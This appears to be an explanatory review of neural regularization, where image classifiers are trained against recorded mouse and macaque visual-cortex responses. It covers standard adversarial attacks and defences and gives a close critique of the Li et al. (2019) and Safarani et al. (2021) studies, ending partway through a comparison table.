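# Training image classifiers on recorded brain responses to make them more robust

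## Fragile image classifiers and recordings from visual cortex

In neural regularization, an image classifier learns to label pictures while an extra term in its training objective pushes its internal representations towards responses recorded in the visual cortex of a mouse, monkey or person looking at pictures. Since 2019, several groups have reported that this makes networks more accurate on images that are noisy, blurred or deliberately tampered with. It is less clear whether it works because the cortical responses contain useful information about how to see, or for more mundane reasons. Some of the gains may also shrink when a competent attacker searches for errors.

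Researchers train image classifiers on brain responses because networks can match or beat people on many recognition tasks and still fail badly when an image changes in ways a person can hardly see (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*).

### From pixels to a label

Most of these experiments use a convolutional neural network, which takes as input a grid of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. The first layer slides a set of small filters, which are patches of weights, over the grid. At every position, the network multiplies each filter's weights by the pixels underneath, adds up the products and usually sets negative totals to zero. The output is therefore high wherever the image contains the pattern that the filter matches. The second layer does the same to the outputs of the first, and so on, with occasional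 steps that shrink the grid. Early filters tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger and more complicated arrangements. A final layer turns the last outputs into one probability per class.

Training sets the network's weights. A loss function measures how little probability the network gave to the correct label. An algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. It repeats this over many passes through the labelled images.

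A layer's representation of an image is the list of numbers the layer outputs for that image. Two photographs with very different pixels can have nearly the same representation in a late layer, and the rest of the network will then treat them alike. A population of neurons also produces a list of numbers for each image, one per neuron, which makes it possible to compare a network with a brain.

The labels alone do not settle what the representations should be, since a great many settings of the weights fit the same training images. A regularizer is an additional term that favours some of those settings over others:

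$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda R$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the classification loss and $\lambda$ sets how much the extra term $R$ counts. In weight decay, a common regularizer, $R$ is the sum of the squared weights, which penalizes large weights. In neural regularization, $R$ measures the mismatch between a layer's representation and the recorded responses. The network needs the recordings only during training, and afterward its only input is an image.

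### Errors that an attacker computes

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$, computed to make a classifier err. Its size is usually measured in one of two norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The attacker may make any change whose norm is at most a budget $\epsilon$. With pixel values from 0 to 1, Shao and colleagues treat an L∞ budget of 3/255 as practically invisible; at 30/255 the noise is clearly visible but still does not fool people. The same change can have very different sizes in the two norms. For example, changing all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image by 3/255 gives an L∞ norm of about 0.012 and an L2 norm of about 4.6.

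Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave both a reason why such tiny changes work and a cheap way to find them. Suppose a classifier's score is just a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of average size $m$. Shift every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score, and the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. The L∞ norm of the change is still only $\epsilon$, but its effect grows with the number of pixels, and images have a lot of pixels. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to it for the same trick to succeed. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step along the sign of the loss gradient, this time the gradient with respect to the pixels:

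$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient each time, and after each step pulls the image back inside the budget, an operation written $\Pi$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

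The standard defence, adversarial training, generates such examples during learning and trains on them with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a game between an attacker who picks the worst perturbation in the allowed set $S$ and a trainer who picks weights to keep even that loss low:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

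On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' network labelled 95.2% of clean test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. It was 56.1% under FGSM, a one-step attack, at the same budget, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness by about ten points. They also found that, at larger budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples gained no resistance to PGD.

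Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. FGSM and PGD, as described above, are white-box attacks, which use the gradients of the network under attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on another network and hopes that it also fools the target. Even white-box attacks can miss perturbations that would fool the network, a failure called gradient masking, which makes the network look safer than it is.

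Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network trained on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, and that adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on random noise of the same maximum size, which left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, because random noise rarely points in the direction that causes errors. They also reported that generic regularization strategies such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not significantly reduce vulnerability. If recorded brain responses acted only as a generic regularizer, there would be little reason to expect training on them to make a classifier much more resistant to attack.

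### Errors that nobody intends

Most degraded images were not altered by an attacker. Distribution shift means that test images differ systematically from the training images, and its best-known benchmark uses common corruptions. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 types of corruption, spanning noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion, to the test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 classes. Each corruption has five levels of severity. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to test how a network handles new ones. Much of the work with neural data uses smaller versions based on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

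Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy over images and over corruptions chosen without regard to the classifier. Adversarial robustness is its accuracy in the worst case, when an attacker has picked the most harmful change within the budget. A network with high average accuracy can still do disastrously in the worst case.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, tested whether training on common perturbations improves adversarial robustness, and vice versa, on a five-class subset of ImageNet. They measured robustness as accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean ones. Training on ten common perturbations raised the average score on those perturbations from 0.85 to 0.97 and the score under white-box PGD attacks from 0.00 to 0.01. Training on PGD examples raised the PGD score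 to 0.42 and left the average over common perturbations at 0.85.

They concluded that the two properties are independent, but their results support a slightly weaker claim. The average stayed the same because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. PGD training raised the score for Gaussian noise from 0.81 to 0.95 and for blur from 0.78 to 0.94, but lowered it for reduced contrast from 0.87 to 0.75 and for shifted images from 0.89 to 0.81. A different mix of perturbations would have given a different average, and seven of the 15 corruptions in the ImageNet benchmark are noises or blurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that an adversarial defence that attackers had already broken still made predictions considerably steadier under mild everyday distortions. It is safer to conclude that neither kind of robustness guarantees the other, and that a single average over corruptions can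 mislead.

In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), a classifier of medical images retained 92% of its clean performance under common corruptions, but only 23% under the FGSM attack and 18% under PGD. A rival model retained larger fractions in all three cases, but its clean performance was worse on most of the datasets, so these fractions overstate its robustness. Robustness also differs between types of distribution shift. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that larger training sets help much more with artistic renderings of objects than with common corruptions, probably because big image collections already contain many drawings but few images with corruptions such as frosted-lens blur.

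### Visual cortex and how to record from it

In primates, object recognition depends on the ventral visual stream, a series of cortical areas running from the back of the brain towards the temple. Neurons in V1, the first area, respond to edges and bars at particular positions and angles. Neurons in V4, in the middle, respond to more complex shapes and textures. Neurons in inferior temporal cortex (IT), at the far end, respond to whole objects or large parts of them, and still respond when those change position or size. Mice also have a V1, though their vision is much coarser.

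Networks trained only to classify images develop a loosely similar order. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) recounts the earlier finding that the late layers of such networks best predict IT responses and the middle layers best predict V4 responses. Researchers can use this correspondence to choose which layer to pair with which area. Jain and colleagues also point out that because V1 neurons respond to such simple features, slight changes to an image alter their responses a good deal. It therefore isn't obvious that copying V1 should make a network more robust.

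The data come from three recording methods. In one of them, two-photon imaging, neurons carry a fluorescent sensor that brightens as calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires, and a laser microscope records the brightness. In mice, this can capture thousands of individually identifiable neurons at once. However, the signal is an indirect measure of firing and fades more slowly than the underlying electrical activity.

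Electrodes record spikes directly, with millisecond timing, but from far fewer cells. For *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) used a 32-channel probe to record 458 neurons in V1 of two awake macaques over 32 sessions, or about 14 per session. Each image was shown for 120 milliseconds, and a neuron's response was the number of spikes it fired between 40 and 160 milliseconds after the image appeared.

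Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can record from large parts of the human brain without surgery. It measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity by several seconds, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. *Using human brain activity to guide machine learning* (Fong, Scheirer and Cox, 2018) used fMRI data with voxels of 2.25 × 2.25 × 2.99 millimetres and one reading about every two seconds. A block of cortex that size holds hundreds of thousands of neurons, so fMRI shows their pooled activity but not the activity of any single cell.

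All of these measurements are noisy, and part of the noise comes from the brain itself, where a neuron's spike count varies between showings of the same picture. Averaging over 40 repeats cuts independent noise only by a factor of about six, and the repeats use up recording time. Safarani and colleagues showed each of their 75 test images 40 to 50 times per session, which left room for roughly 12,000 other presentations, drawn from 24,000 training images. A typical neuron's response to a given training image was therefore recorded once or never. Because of this noise, many experiments first fit a predictive model to the recordings and use its cleaner predictions as training targets in place of the raw data.

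### From weighting examples to sharing representations

Fong and colleagues had earlier used brain data to train a classifier in a simpler way. They took fMRI responses from one person who had viewed 1,386 photographs of natural scenes, and trained a first classifier to tell from the voxels alone whether a picture contained, say, an animal. They turned this classifier's confidence into a weight $c_x$ between 0 and 1 for each picture $x$, a rough index of how easily the brain had recognized the category. They then trained a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary between two classes, on features of the images themselves. When a training picture fell on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, they multiplied the usual penalty by $1 + c_x$, so mistakes on pictures that the brain had recognized easily were penalized up to twice as heavily.

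Fong and colleagues tested four categories (humans, animals, buildings and foods), and accuracy improved significantly in all of them. The gain was large with hand-designed features that summarize edge directions and smaller with features from a convolutional network, perhaps because those already contained some of the information in the brain data. Weights from a brain area that responds to bodies contributed most for humans and animals, and weights from an area that responds to places contributed for buildings and foods. This difference counts against the idea that any uneven weighting would have worked as well, but the study did not include the direct check of assigning the weights to the wrong pictures and training again. It also did not test robustness to attacks or unfamiliar corruptions. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that reducing each response pattern to one number per picture discards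 nearly all the information in it.

Fabian Sinz and colleagues proposed the neural co-training hypothesis in *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It holds that a network which learns to classify images and predict neural responses, using the same internal representation for both, will take on some of the brain's useful inductive biases and generalize better. Inductive bias is the combined effect of architecture, learning rule and everything else that decides how a learner generalizes when its training data are consistent with more than one answer. Sinz and colleagues argue that artificial networks have rather unspecific biases, so they often rely on patterns that hold only in the training images, and that brains must have better biases because they generalize across drastic changes in what reaches the eye. Nobody knows the brain's wiring in enough detail to copy it, as Safarani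 and colleagues note, but experimenters can record how neurons represent an image.

The weak point is the assumption that a network trained to reproduce the brain's responses will also acquire its biases. The recordings cover a few hundred or a few thousand neurons responding mostly to clean images, so they don't directly constrain how a network handles noisy ones. Researchers hope that the easiest way to reproduce the responses is to compute features like the brain's, and that those features will also work well on images outside the recordings. This could fail if human robustness depends on something that a short, averaged response leaves out, such as feedback from later areas to earlier ones. The extra loss term could also improve the network for reasons unrelated to what the neurons represent, and the improvement could be mistaken for evidence that the method works as intended. *Learning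 From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, by Li, Brendel and colleagues in the same year, was one of the first attempts to test the idea, using recordings from the visual cortex of mice.

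## Matching the similarity structure of mouse visual cortex

Li and colleagues added a loss term that trains the network to represent two photographs about as similarly as mouse V1 does, judged by the patterns of activity they evoke there. The network does not have to reproduce the activity of particular neurons. This approach requires measuring how similar two activity patterns are, and much of the method is designed to keep noise from overwhelming that measurement.

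### Eight scans of mouse V1

The mice were awake, with their heads held still, and could run on a treadmill while photographs appeared in front of them for half a second each. Two-photon imaging recorded about 8,000 neurons at once. In each scan, the experimenters used 5,100 different ImageNet photographs, which they converted to grayscale and shrank to 64 × 36 pixels. They showed 5,000 of these once and the other 100 ten times each, for 6,000 presentations. The training targets are averages over eight such scans, and the scans' labels suggest that they all came from three mice.

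Li and colleagues explain in the published version of their paper that they used mice because genetic tools make recordings on this scale possible in them, and because vision is still one of a mouse's major senses. One of the paper's three reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had asked why they chose mice, which the reviewer called "pretty much blind". The researchers used grayscale pictures because mice are not sensitive to the colours that matter to people.

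### From activity to a table of similarities

Some neurons respond much more reliably than others, so Li and colleagues first give each neuron $a$ a weight:

$$w_a = \frac{\sigma_a}{\eta_a}$$

Here the signal, $\sigma_a$, is the standard deviation, across the 100 repeated photographs, of the neuron's average response to each one. The noise, $\eta_a$, is how much its responses vary between showings of the same photograph. If two neurons both have a signal of 2, but one has a noise of 4 and the other a noise of 1, their weights are 0.5 and 2. The next step multiplies responses in pairs, so each weight is squared, and the more reliable neuron has 16 times the influence of the noisier one.

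For each photograph $i$, the weighted responses of all the neurons form one long vector $r_i$. Li and colleagues subtract the average vector over all photographs, $\bar{r}$, which removes whatever the neurons do regardless of the picture, and rescale the result to length one. The similarity of two photographs is then a dot product:

$$e_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\lVert r_i - \bar{r} \rVert}, \qquad S_{ij} = e_i \cdot e_j$$

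The similarity between two response patterns is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the patterns are the same apart from their overall strength, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The table of all these values is called a representational similarity matrix, and for 5,000 photographs it covers about 12.5 million different pairs.

The rows and columns of the matrix stand for photographs, so researchers can average matrices that come from different neurons in different animals. Averaging only makes sense if the matrices resemble each other. Li and colleagues checked this using the 100 repeated photographs and found much the same structure across days and mice. Recording a different set of neurons changed the similarities far less than the ordinary variation between showings did.

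That ordinary variation is a serious problem for the other 5,000 photographs, which appeared only once. On the repeated photographs, similarities computed from single showings had a correlation of 0.39 with the averages over many showings. Noise also pulls the values towards zero. It adds a random component that lengthens each vector, and random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If noise contributes as much as the signal to each vector's squared length, a true similarity of 0.6 is measured as about 0.3.

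### Denoising the responses

Li and colleagues therefore fitted a predictive model to the recordings, using a small convolutional network with three layers and a linear readout. Each neuron's predicted response is a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs. As Turishcheva, Burg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reproducibility of predictive networks for mouse visual cortex*, models of this kind learn one set of nonlinear features shared by all the neurons, and each neuron has its own weights for combining them.

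The model removes noise because the random part of a response can't be predicted from the picture, so as long as the model can't memorize individual trials, it can learn only the part that depends on the picture. The model also takes the mouse's pupil position, pupil size and running speed as inputs, because eye movements shift the picture on the retina and running changes how strongly V1 responds. These inputs let Li and colleagues separate such influences from the response to the picture itself.

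They then recomputed the similarities from the predicted responses. This time they also multiplied each neuron's weight by $v_a$, the correlation between its predicted and measured responses, so that poorly predicted neurons would count for less. On the repeated photographs, the new similarities had a correlation of 0.73 with the averaged measurements and spanned a wider range. The averages still contain some noise, so the true agreement may be higher.

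One reviewer asked how accurate the predictive model was. The published paper defines $v_a$ but gives no typical value. Li and colleagues fitted the model to the 5,000 photographs shown once and kept the 100 repeated ones for evaluation, so the 0.73 was measured on photographs the model was not trained on. However, the image classifier's targets are the model's predictions for the 5,000 training photographs, and these could contain some noise that the model fitted. Li and colleagues regularized the model heavily, which should limit this.

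The classifier therefore learns from mouse responses only indirectly, through another convolutional network that Li and colleagues fitted to those responses. Any bias built into that network, for example by its small filters or heavy regularization, can end up in the targets along with information from the cortex. None of the study's controls cleanly separates the network's biases from the cortex's contribution.

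### The loss, worked through for one pair

The main classifier was a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output. Li and colleagues saw no principled way to decide in advance which of its layers should correspond to V1. They picked five layers, evenly spaced from layer 1 to layer 17, and computed the similarity of each pair of photographs at each of them, again as a cosine between vectors with the average subtracted. A weighted sum combines the five values:

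$$S_{ij}^{\text{CNN}} = \sum_k \gamma_k \, S_{ij}^{\text{CNN-}k}, \qquad \gamma_k \geq 0, \quad \sum_k \gamma_k = 1$$

Training adjusts the layer weights $\gamma_k$ together with the rest of the network. The weights all start at 0.2, but one usually ends up near 1 and the others near 0. Li and colleagues checked which layer had the largest weight in two or three networks at each of several regularization strengths. It was most often layer 5, sometimes layer 9, and never layer 13 or 17. In half of the networks with the strongest regularization, it was layer 1. They attribute this concentration of weight on one layer to competition between the layers, in which training keeps adjusting whichever layer is easiest to change until that layer does all the matching.

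Two reviewers were unhappy with this arrangement. One wanted guidance on which layers to include, and the other asked why Li and colleagues made the weights trainable instead of taking a plain average. The collapse partly resolves the first concern, since training selects the layer. But the mouse data then directly constrain only one fairly early layer. Later layers can still amplify small differences in that layer's output, and the extra term can limit this only through its effect on their input.

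The full loss is $L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{similarity}}$, with the similarity loss as the regularizer:

$$L_{\text{similarity}} = \Big[\operatorname{arctanh}\big(S_{ij}^{\text{CNN}}\big) - \operatorname{arctanh}\big(S_{ij}^{\text{neural}}\big)\Big]^2$$

Suppose the similarity of two photographs is 0.6 in the mouse data and 0.2 in the network. The inverse hyperbolic tangent, arctanh, turns 0.6 into 0.693 and 0.2 into 0.203. The difference is 0.490, and its square is about 0.24. With $\alpha = 20$, the value in the main experiments, a batch of pairs that were all this far off would add 4.8 to the loss. For comparison, a classifier that gives each of ten classes the same probability has a classification loss of 2.3. Much of the gradient descent update would therefore go toward making the network represent the two photographs in each pair more similarly.

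The arctanh stretches the range from −1 to 1 over the whole number line, so an error of a given size increases the loss more near the ends. Suppose the mouse similarity were 0.95 and the network's 0.55. The gap is again 0.4, but the loss is now 1.47, about six times as large. The loss penalizes the network most for separating pictures that mouse V1 responds to in nearly the same way. Statisticians call this function the Fisher transform and use it to compute confidence intervals for correlations.

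Each training step computed the classification loss on a batch of CIFAR pictures, then the similarity loss on a batch of pairs of the ImageNet photographs that the mice had viewed. The same convolutional filters processed both batches, since they can slide over a picture of any size. The second batch roughly doubled the training time, to about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. The mice had not seen the CIFAR pictures, so any benefit has to carry over from the ImageNet photographs to the CIFAR pictures.

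### Accuracy under random noise

Li and colleagues tested the trained networks on grayscale CIFAR-10 pictures with Gaussian noise added. At the highest noise level, the network trained with the mouse similarities labelled about 50% of the pictures correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network trained without an extra loss term and 10% for guessing. However, the network trained with the mouse similarities was slightly less accurate on clean pictures.

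After a reviewer objected that they had used only one dataset and one architecture, they trained a larger network, ResNet34, on CIFAR-100 and got similar results. They also varied the regularization strength $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 2$ the network did about as well on noisy images as one with no regularizer, and its accuracy on them rose steadily as $\alpha$ increased. These runs took their targets from a single scan, yet at $\alpha = 16$ the result was qualitatively the same as in the main experiment. Averaging over eight scans may therefore matter much less than denoising each one.

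As controls, Li and colleagues trained some networks on a shuffled neural similarity matrix, in which the values no longer belonged to the right pairs of images, and others on similarities from VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet. They took the VGG19 similarities from the layer that earlier research had found to be most like V1. Both controls improved accuracy on noisy images, but by less than the mouse similarities did.

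The last comparison computed the similarities directly from the measured responses in the same mouse recordings, without the predictive model. It didn't give the same improvement, which Li and colleagues attribute to the variability of the responses. That explanation is plausible given the correlation of 0.39 for single showings. The raw similarities would also shrink towards zero, so they would be a poor target even where they ranked the pairs correctly.

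Switching from raw to denoised targets removes noise, but it also introduces a convolutional network whose responses vary smoothly with the picture, and some of the benefit could come from the network. Li and colleagues suggest treating the shuffled matrix as the output of a badly trained predictive model, and they take its poor performance as evidence that good training matters. This comparison is not very convincing, because even a badly trained convolutional network tends to respond similarly to similar pictures, and shuffling destroys that relationship completely. A better control would compute similarities from the same predictive model with random weights, or after fitting it to shuffled responses.

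### Resistance to attack

Li and colleagues also had a reason to expect some protection against adversarial perturbations. An adversarial picture looks the same to a person as the original, so the two probably evoke similar activity in the visual cortex, and a network with a brain-like representation should treat them alike. But the mice never saw adversarial pictures. Each training pair consists of two different, clean photographs, so the targets contain no direct information about tiny changes to a single picture. Also, two pictures that look the same to a person may not evoke similar activity in mouse V1, where neurons can respond differently even to pictures that an animal would not tell apart.

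To measure robustness, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would change the label of each of 1,000 test pictures and took the median. For the L∞ norm they used PGD, with seven step sizes and up to 200 steps. For the L2 norm they used a boundary attack, which works backwards from a picture that the network already puts in another class:

1. It searches along the line between that picture and the original until it finds the point where the network's label changes.
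2. It uses the gradient of the difference between the two highest class scores to estimate how the boundary between the classes runs near that point.
3. It moves along the boundary towards the original, keeping all the pixel values valid, and repeats the process.

Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, who helped develop this attack, co-wrote the paper. The attack found smaller perturbations on every network than the leading L2 attack of the time.

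| Target of the extra loss term | Median L∞ | Median L2 | Share of the neural gain (L∞ / L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 | – |
| VGG19 similarities | 0.0028 | 0.11 | 33% / 50% |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 | 56% / 50% |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 | 100% / 100% |

Networks trained on the mouse similarities were the most robust in both norms, withstanding perturbations 36% larger than the unregularized network did in L∞ and 44% larger in L2. Training on the shuffled matrix gave roughly half of that gain (the share is approximate because the medians are rounded). The networks trained on the correct similarities withstood perturbations only 13% larger in L∞ and 18% larger in L2 than the shuffled networks did, and this is the part of the gain that depends on which pictures the mouse responses belong to.

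It's a little surprising that a shuffled matrix helps. Its values are unrelated to the pictures, so unless the network memorizes individual pairs, the best it can do is give every pair roughly the same intermediate similarity. That would discourage the layer from responding in the same way to everything, which may be useful. Networks trained on the shuffled matrix also processed an extra batch of ImageNet pictures at every step, unlike the unregularized networks. Li and colleagues don't say whether they shuffled the photographs or the individual entries of the matrix. Some arrangement of vectors could still produce the similarities if they shuffled the photographs, but generally not if they shuffled the entries, which would make the matrix harder to match and a less suitable control.

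The VGG19 result is more encouraging for the hypothesis. Its similarities depend on the content of the pictures and come from features that are good for recognition, yet they gave no more protection than the shuffled ones. So meaningful similarities are not enough, and something about the mouse targets in particular seems to help. Whatever helps need not be specific to the cortex, since Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, later got comparable robustness from targets computed from the pixels alone.

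All of these perturbations are extremely small. Ordinary image files store brightness in 255 steps, and 0.0034 is less than one step. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an adversarially trained network withstands L∞ perturbations more than eight times as large. The gain against random noise looks much more impressive, partly because random noise is much less efficient at causing errors. If the noise levels are standard deviations on the same pixel scale, the highest level, 0.08, changes a 32 × 32 grayscale picture by about 2.6 in the L2 norm. The regularized network still labels half of those pictures correctly, while an adversarial change of 0.13 is enough to make it mislabel half of the test pictures.

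*Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023) found a larger relative gain. Attacks on a mouse-regularized network needed a median L∞ perturbation of 2.89/255, compared with 1.25/255 for the baseline. These sizes are not comparable with those from 2019, because each attack had to produce a particular wrong label, chosen at random, which takes a larger perturbation than producing any wrong label. The researchers compared the regularized network only with the baseline, so their results don't show how much of the larger gain a shuffled target would have given.

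The 2019 supplement reports further attacks on newer networks, whose training targets came from an improved predictive model. It adds two norms: L0, the number of pixels changed, and L1, the sum of the absolute changes. Li and colleagues write in the text that robustness increased in L1, L2 and L∞, but the figure caption lists L0, L1 and L∞. They argue that gradient masking is an unlikely explanation because the attacks worked equally well on all the networks in L0. That argument depends on robustness in L0 being unchanged, which the caption contradicts. Even if the text is right, equal performance in L0 is only indirect evidence about the other norms. The variety of attacks is more reassuring, although most of them rely on gradients.

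### What the reviewers wanted to know

The area chair who accepted Li and colleagues' paper considered the experiments well designed and controlled, and asked mainly for a better account of related work. The reviewers also questioned what the result means. One called the idea "cool" but could not see what a neuroscientist or an engineer should conclude from it. This reviewer asked what the mouse similarities contained that the ordinary network lacked, and suggested training a network on the similarity term alone to see what that representation could and could not do. Another suggestion was to test more meaningful changes than pixel noise, such as rotating an object in three dimensions or altering the lighting. The published paper includes neither experiment.

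The other reviewers worried that the method is a lot of work for a more robust classifier, since it requires collecting responses from thousands of neurons, fitting a predictive model and then training on two objectives together. One asked whether more recordings would improve the result, but the study doesn't measure how robustness depends on the number of photographs or neurons.

Li and colleagues say they do not know which aspects of the neural representation make the method work, and call this the most important question. They planned to look for the input patterns that most excite the regularized network's units, and for the subset of neurons responsible for the gain in robustness. They thought that if they found the principle, engineers could build it into a network without needing the recordings. According to the 2023 study, much of the robustness comes from relying on coarser image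 detail.

### Why match similarities instead of responses?

The more direct way to use the recordings would be to attach a linear readout to one of the classifier's layers and train it to predict each neuron's response. Li and colleagues argue that this constrains the network too loosely. Write the layer's output as a vector $f$ and the readout's weights as a matrix $W$, so that the predicted responses are $Wf$. Now change the layer so that it outputs $Af$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix, and change the readout to $WA^{-1}$. The predictions are exactly the same:

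$$(WA^{-1})(Af) = Wf$$

The similarities, however, are usually different. Suppose a layer has two features, and two photographs give the values (1, 1) and (1, −1), measured from each feature's average. These vectors are perpendicular, so their similarity is 0. If the network triples the first feature, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the similarity rises to 0.8. A readout can cancel this change by dividing its first weight by three, so the change would affect a loss based on similarities but not one based on predicted responses.

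This matters for robustness because a readout can ignore features it doesn't need. A layer could contain everything needed to predict the mouse neurons, along with fragile features that respond strongly to tiny changes in the picture. The readout would predict the responses perfectly by giving the fragile features a weight of zero, while the classifier kept using those features. With a similarity loss, strong extra features would distort the cosines and raise the loss.

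The argument is mathematically sound, but a tighter constraint is not always more useful. Cosine similarities over thousands of neurons mostly reflect the few directions in which the population's activity varies most, so a network can match them well and still miss finer distinctions that individual neurons make. By 2023, Li and colleagues also saw some merit in the alternative, noting that a shallow readout can't compute much by itself, so the network before it has to encode the neural features. This guarantees that the features are present, but it doesn't prevent the network from also encoding fragile ones.

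Researchers disagree about how strict the match should be. According to *Mind over metrics*, an essay in The Transmitter on comparing brains and AI models, the literature is "hopelessly replete" with competing measures of similarity between neural populations. In *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, Kapitonova and Ball (2026) used recordings from macaque motor cortex to train networks to move a simulated arm. Their similarity measure rewards correlations between linear combinations of the network's internal states and linear combinations of the recorded activity, which allows much of the stretching that the similarity loss penalizes. In most of their comparisons, these networks reached their targets more accurately than networks trained on shuffled recordings.

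Li and colleagues did not train a readout on the mouse data for comparison, so only the mathematical argument supports their preference for similarities. Safarani and colleagues instead trained a classifier to predict neurons' responses directly, using their recordings from macaque V1.

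## Classifying images while predicting macaque V1 responses

Safarani and colleagues trained a network to label photographs and predict V1 responses at the same time, and they describe this as the first test of the neural co-training hypothesis. Sinz, the paper's senior author, had proposed the hypothesis with others.

### Recordings and a choice of scale

The two macaques viewed 24,075 grayscale ImageNet photographs from 964 categories. On each trial, a monkey kept its eyes on a small red spot while 15 photographs appeared back to back over 1.8 seconds, and then got a drop of juice. The experimenters first mapped which part of the visual field the neurons near the probe responded to, then centred the photographs there. Each photograph spanned 6.7 degrees, about the size of a tennis ball a little over half a metre away.

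A network's filters have a fixed width in pixels, but a V1 neuron responds to a patch with a fixed width in degrees of visual angle, so experimenters must choose how many pixels make up a degree. Safarani and colleagues tried several resolutions. For each one, they fitted a network's early layers to the neural data, froze those layers and trained the rest to classify Tiny ImageNet. Coarser resolutions gave better classification, and the team chose 14 pixels per degree as the best compromise between classifying images and predicting V1 responses. How much V1-like features help a classifier therefore depends partly on the chosen resolution.

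### Five shared layers and two outputs

The classifier is a version of VGG-19, a standard network with 16 convolutional layers in five blocks. Both tasks share the first five convolutional layers. The fifth, conv-3-1, is the first layer of the third block, and earlier research had found that it predicted V1 responses better than any other layer of VGG-19. The network then splits into two branches. One produces the class label through eleven more convolutional layers and a final stage, and the other is a readout that predicts the neural responses directly from the output of conv-3-1.

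For each neuron, the readout learns a position on the layer's grid and a weight for every feature that the layer computes there, then predicts the spike count from the weighted sum. During training, the readout draws the position from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, so it tests neighbouring positions before converging on one. Each position in conv-3-1 covers a patch of 24 × 24 pixels, or about 1.7 degrees at the chosen scale. Because the readout is so simple, the shared layers have to supply the V1-like features.

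Like Li and colleagues, the researchers used a predictive model to remove trial-to-trial noise from the targets. They fitted a separate network, the Monkey Predictor, to the recorded spike counts and used it to predict how all 458 neurons would respond to each of the 100,000 training pictures in Tiny ImageNet. This gave them 45.8 million target values for the same pictures that the classifier was learning to classify.

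### Learning the balance between the tasks

In the mouse study, the researchers set the strength of the neural term by hand. Safarani and colleagues let training find it, using two trainable noise parameters, $\sigma_c$ for classification and $\sigma_n$ for neural prediction:

$$L = \frac{1}{\sigma_c^2} L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2} L_{\text{MSE}} + \log \sigma_c + \log \sigma_n$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss and $L_{\text{MSE}}$ is the mean squared difference between the network's neural predictions and their targets. Raising a noise parameter reduces the weight of its task, and the logarithms stop the parameters from growing without limit. For given values of the two losses, setting the derivatives to zero shows where the parameters come to rest:

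$$\sigma_c^2 = 2L_{\text{CE}}, \qquad \sigma_n^2 = L_{\text{MSE}}$$

Each weighted loss is then ½, so neither task can dominate the other. If the classification loss is 2 and the neural loss is 0.5, their weights are 0.25 and 1. If the neural loss then falls to 0.1, its weight rises to 5. Substituting these weights back into the formula leaves half the logarithm of each loss plus a constant, so a 10% reduction in either loss lowers the total by the same amount. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (Guo, Choksi and colleagues, 2024) later used nearly the same formula to co-train networks on electrical recordings from the human scalp.

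### Comparison networks

The researchers call the main network MTL-Monkey, where MTL stands for multi-task learning. They compared it with four others, training each kind from five random starting points. The accuracies below are for undistorted Tiny ImageNet pictures, where random guessing would score 0.5%.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy |
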